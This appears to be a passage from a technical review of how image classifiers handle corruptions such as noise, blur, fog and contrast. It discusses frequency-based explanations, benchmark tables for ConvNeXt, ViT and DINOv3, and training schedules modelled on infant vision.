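The 21k version of ConvNeXt-L has an mCE of 41.1 in this comparison, while Wang and colleagues measured 47.0 for a ConvNeXt-L with the same pretraining. The two results probably come from different checkpoints or image sizes, so Wang's finding that ConvNeXt does not improve with size may not hold for every version of the network.

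### Gains on noise and on blur

The average error on the three kinds of noise fell from 47% with ResNet-152 to 34% with ConvNeXt-L without ImageNet-21k pretraining, while the average error on the four kinds of blur fell from 54% to 47%. A newer design, more parameters and probably a newer training recipe helped about twice as much on noise as on blur. The comparison seems to include three architectures both with and without ImageNet-21k pretraining, which shows the effect of the extra images.

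| Network | Noise error without → with ImageNet-21k (%) | Blur error without → with ImageNet-21k (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 34 → 31 | 47 → 40 |
| Swin-B | 44 → 33 | 52 → 43 |
| DeiT III-L | 29 → 38 | 41 → 39 |

Errors on blur fell in all three cases, by two to nine points. Errors on noise fell by as much as 11 points in one case and rose by as much as nine in another. DeiT III-L without extra images is the best of the 18 networks on all three kinds of noise, but pretraining on ten times as many images removed that advantage. The two versions probably had different training recipes, and robustness to noise seems to depend on the recipe more than robustness to blur does.

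### Noise, blur and spatial frequency

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, explain such differences by the spatial frequencies that each corruption changes. They subtract the clean image $X$ from the corrupted image $C(X)$ and compute the share of the difference that lies in the high frequencies:

$$\frac{\lVert H(C(X)-X)\rVert^2}{\lVert C(X)-X\rVert^2}$$

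where $H$ is a filter that keeps only high frequencies. Suppose an image consists of a coarse wave with energy 100 and a fine wave with energy 1, roughly the imbalance found in photographs.

- Blur might leave 95% of the coarse wave's height and 10% of the fine wave's. The coarse wave then changes by 0.05² × 100 = 0.25 and the fine one by 0.9² × 1 = 0.81, so 76% of the change is in the high frequency.
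- Halving the contrast changes the coarse wave by 25 and the fine one by 0.25, so only 1% of the change is in the high frequency.
- White noise adds the same energy to both, so the share is 50%.

By this measure, noise and blur are both high-frequency corruptions, although noise adds fine detail and blur removes it. Fog and contrast are low-frequency. A network that relies on coarse shapes should therefore do well on noise and blur but badly on fog and contrast.

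To test this, Yin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ordinary images, on images with Gaussian noise, and on filtered images. The low-pass filter kept only the central 45×45 block of each image's frequencies, about 4% of them, and so removed waves shorter than about ten pixels. The high-pass filter removed only the lowest frequencies. The table shows accuracy on corruptions that the team generated in memory, averaged over the five severities.

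| Test images | Ordinary (%) | Trained on noise (%) | Low-pass filter (%) | High-pass filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2 | 74.3 | 70.8 | 75.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9 | 69.6 | 49.0 | 39.8 |
| Glass blur | 41.9 | 52.2 | 60.0 | 34.6 |
| Defocus blur | 50.2 | 52.9 | 58.0 | 44.1 |
| Zoom blur | 36.6 | 36.5 | 41.8 | 28.3 |
| Pixelation | 58.3 | 61.7 | 67.9 | 52.4 |
| JPEG compression | 66.3 | 70.0 | 56.9 | 63.9 |
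| Fog | 57.2 | 47.4 | 40.3 | 64.6 |
| Contrast | 44.5 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 49.1 |
| Average of 12 types | 50.9 | 57.4 | 52.4 | 47.9 |

Training on noise raised accuracy on Gaussian noise by 25 points and lowered it on fog and contrast by nine or ten points. The low-pass filter raised accuracy on glass blur by 18 points and lowered it on fog by 17, while the high-pass filter had the opposite effect. An average would hide most of these differences, since the low-pass network is only 1.5 points better than the ordinary one overall.

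The frequency explanation has exceptions. In tests by Yin and colleagues, a low-pass filter reduced accuracy on JPEG-compressed images, even though JPEG compression mostly damages fine detail. A similar filter did help on JPEG images in their CIFAR-10 tests. Training on low-frequency noise also failed to protect against fog. When they trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise that matched fog's strength at every frequency, its accuracy on the fog corruption at the highest severity fell from 74% to 46%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies, where photographs hold little energy, much more easily than low ones.

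The trade-off is not inevitable either. AutoAugment, without its brightness and contrast changes, raised the ResNet-50's average to 58.8% and improved 11 of the 12 types, with a small loss on zoom blur. Its training images vary in many ways, so a network trained on them cannot safely ignore any single frequency band. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) report that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on its dataset, training method and architecture. They measure this sensitivity with the Fourier transform of the network's gradient with respect to the image. Penalizing it during training improved accuracy in their robustness tests.

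The frequency account may also explain why ViTs had a larger lead on zoom blur than on Gaussian noise in the tests by Benz and colleagues, since blur removes the fine detail that ViTs use least. If the account is right, ViTs should also be weak on fog and contrast, and contrast was the exception in Paul and Chen's tests of ViT. But in the 2023 comparison, ViT-L and ConvNeXt-L, both pretrained on ImageNet-21k, have the same mCE of 41.1, and ViT-L is as good on fog and slightly better on contrast. The only large difference is on glass blur, where ViT-L has an error of 44% and ConvNeXt-L 52%.

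### What blur destroys for good

Blur multiplies every wave in the image by a factor that depends on its frequency. For a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ pixels, a wave with $f$ cycles per pixel shrinks by

$$k(f)=e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2f^2}$$

A Gaussian blur with $\sigma=3$ pixels weakens fine detail much more than coarse detail. If a wave varies by 50 grey levels around its mean and is 32 pixels long, it keeps 84% of its height, or 42 levels. A wave 8 pixels long keeps 6%, or about three levels. A sharpening filter could in principle restore it, but would amplify any noise by the same factor. A wave 4 pixels long shrinks to less than a thousandth of a level. Rounding to whole levels in the image file erases it, so no network can recover it from the picture.

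Pixel noise obscures a fine pattern without removing it, so averaging over repeats of the pattern can recover it. Lowering the contrast shrinks all differences in pixel brightness by the same factor, so rescaling can undo it except for rounding errors.

Networks can classify most images from the shapes that remain after moderate blur. The low-pass network above, trained on images with no waves shorter than about ten pixels, reached 70.8% accuracy on such images, 5.4 points below the ordinary ResNet-50. Most of the accuracy an ordinary network loses on moderate blur therefore comes from its reliance on the missing detail. Stronger blur does remove necessary information. When Yin and colleagues filtered images so heavily that they looked like blobs of colour, a network trained on them was right only a little over 30% of the time.

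ImageNet-C's glass blur simulates frosted glass by blurring the image and randomly swapping nearby pixels, which removes fine detail and adds false detail at the edges. This may be why the low-pass filter helped most on glass blur. Anti-aliasing filters and fixed front ends modelled on the visual cortex also reduce a network's use of fine detail, but neither brought large gains on blur for a ResNet-50.

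### The strongest severity

Averages over five severities also hide how networks do at the highest severity, where CLIP without fine-tuning classified only a quarter of the glass-blurred images correctly. For newer and larger networks, the most detailed results by corruption type come from Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*. They trained linear probes on the features of 15 frozen networks with up to seven billion parameters, using CIFAR-10 and three severity-5 sets from CIFAR-10-C. The table shows accuracy in percent for probes on the last layer's output.

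| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean | Contrast | Motion blur | Speckle noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L, ImageNet-21k labels | 307 | 94.9 | 90.2 | 79.5 | 74.5 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L | 307 | 99.0 | 96.1 | 87.4 | 85.3 |
| DINOv2 ViT-g | 1,100 | 99.3 | 97.9 | 91.1 | 90.0 |
| AIMv2-3B | 2,700 | 99.1 | 95.3 | 90.8 | 81.6 |
| DINOv3 ViT-L | 307 | 98.8 | 95.6 | 87.5 | 88.4 |
| DINOv3 7B | 7,000 | 99.6 | 99.0 | 96.0 | 93.8 |

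The largest network has nearly solved contrast. It makes a third as many errors as DINOv3's ViT-L on motion blur and about half as many on speckle noise, but its error rate on both is still above the 0.4% for clean images.

These scores are not comparable with those on ImageNet-C. Each probe was trained on 8,000 images with one corruption and tested on 2,000 others with the same corruption, so its score measures how much class information the features still contain. This is an easier test than classifying images with a corruption that was absent from training. CIFAR-10 images are also only 32 pixels wide, and Odonnat and colleagues enlarged them to 224, which turned each noisy pixel into a smooth spot about seven pixels wide. The resulting noise is much coarser than ImageNet-C's, which may be why speckle noise was harder than blur for most of these networks.

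AIMv2-3B has more than twice as many parameters as DINOv2's ViT-g and matches it on clean images and motion blur, but is eight points worse on speckle noise. Under the frequency account, this may be because DINOv2 trains on blurred crops, which should make it rely less on fine detail and lose less accuracy when noise covers that detail.

Frozen features can also lose information that the picture still contains. A probe on a frozen 86-million-parameter ViT-B classified 60.1% of images with speckle noise correctly, but the same network reached 89.6% after fine-tuning on such images. Some of that information was still available elsewhere in the frozen network, since probing the best combination of layer and module raised its accuracy on speckle noise to 70.6%. On clean images, the gain was less than a point.

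In a separate test, Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on five corruption types at severities 1, 3 and 5. As severity rose, choosing the best place to probe the network helped more, and that place moved to earlier layers, apparently because the last layers specialise in images like those in pretraining. These gains are upper limits because the team chose the best place by its test accuracy. For the seven-billion-parameter DINOv3, it added only 0.5 points on speckle noise and 0.3 points on motion blur, so choosing a better place to probe can recover little accuracy on those corruptions.

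### Training on blurred images

Training on blurred images as in the low-pass experiment lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy on clean, foggy and low-contrast pictures. Training on a broader mixture of corruptions works better. For each corruption type in CIFAR-10-C, Yin and colleagues trained a network on all the other types they could generate, at the same severity, and tested it on the one they had left out.

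| Corruption left out of training | Ordinary network (%) | Trained on the other types (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 85.0 |
| Defocus blur | 84.6 | 95.0 |
| Zoom blur | 80.5 | 94.1 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 90.2 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 90.2 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 90.6 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 94.1 |

Accuracy rose most on corruption types similar to those in the training set. The network tested on defocus blur had been trained on Gaussian, glass and zoom blur. Accuracy on fog, which had no similar type in the training set, barely rose. These results fit a 2018 comparison of people and networks by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, cited by Yin and colleagues, which found that training on some corruptions often does not carry over to others. Glass blur remained the hardest type in this experiment too.

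### A schedule modelled on infant vision

People also learn to see from blurred images, because newborns have poor sight. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) turned measurements of human sight from birth to age 25 into a training schedule. Early training images are blurred, pale in colour and stripped of low-contrast patterns, and all three limits gradually relax. In the version they studied most closely, one epoch stands for two months of life, so 150 epochs cover the 25 years. All the tests used sharp images.

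The main measure is shape bias, the share of choices that follow shape when shape and texture conflict. On a dataset of 1.5 million images, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 0.34 and 63.0% clean accuracy. One setting of the schedule raised these to 0.70 and 65.0%, and a stronger setting gave a shape bias of 0.90 with lower accuracy.

Lu and colleagues then applied the three limits separately and in combination. Blur alone raised shape bias only to 0.41, and blur with reduced colour to 0.44, whereas the contrast limit raised it to 0.73 and all three together to 0.85. Earlier work on infant-like training had concentrated on blur, which apparently mattered less than contrast. The network also chose shapes less often when it saw the same degrees of blur, contrast and colour in random order. The team trained only one network per combination, but the gap between 0.41 and 0.73 is too large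 to be due to the random seed.

Lu and colleagues report that their networks are also more resilient to image corruptions. Part of that gain is expected, because their schedule trains the networks on blurred and low-contrast images, and ImageNet-C tests both. Shape bias alone is also weak evidence of robustness, as Vishniakov and colleagues showed with their matched pairs.

### Comparison with people

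Adults choose the shape in about 96% of these conflicts and four-year-olds in about 90%. Lu and colleagues report that most networks choose it in 20% to 40%, whatever their architecture or training set size. More data and parameters have narrowed this gap but not closed it. In tests by Bhojanapalli and colleagues, a ViT-L pretrained on 300 million images chose the shape in at most about 60% of cases.

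People also recognise shapes formed by several parts of a scene, such as an outline made of trees and clouds. An ordinary ResNet-50 named 9% of these hidden shapes, the best ViT that Lu and colleagues tested named 17%, and their own ResNet-50 with the infant schedule named 36%. Among general-purpose models of the time, Gemini 2.0 Flash named 21% and ChatGPT-4o named 15%.

The large caption-trained networks beat the best human observer on LAION-C, so a network can match people on distorted images while using different cues. The frequency results suggest that the cues still matter for blur because outlines survive a blur that erases texture, so a network that depends on texture loses more of what it uses than a person does.
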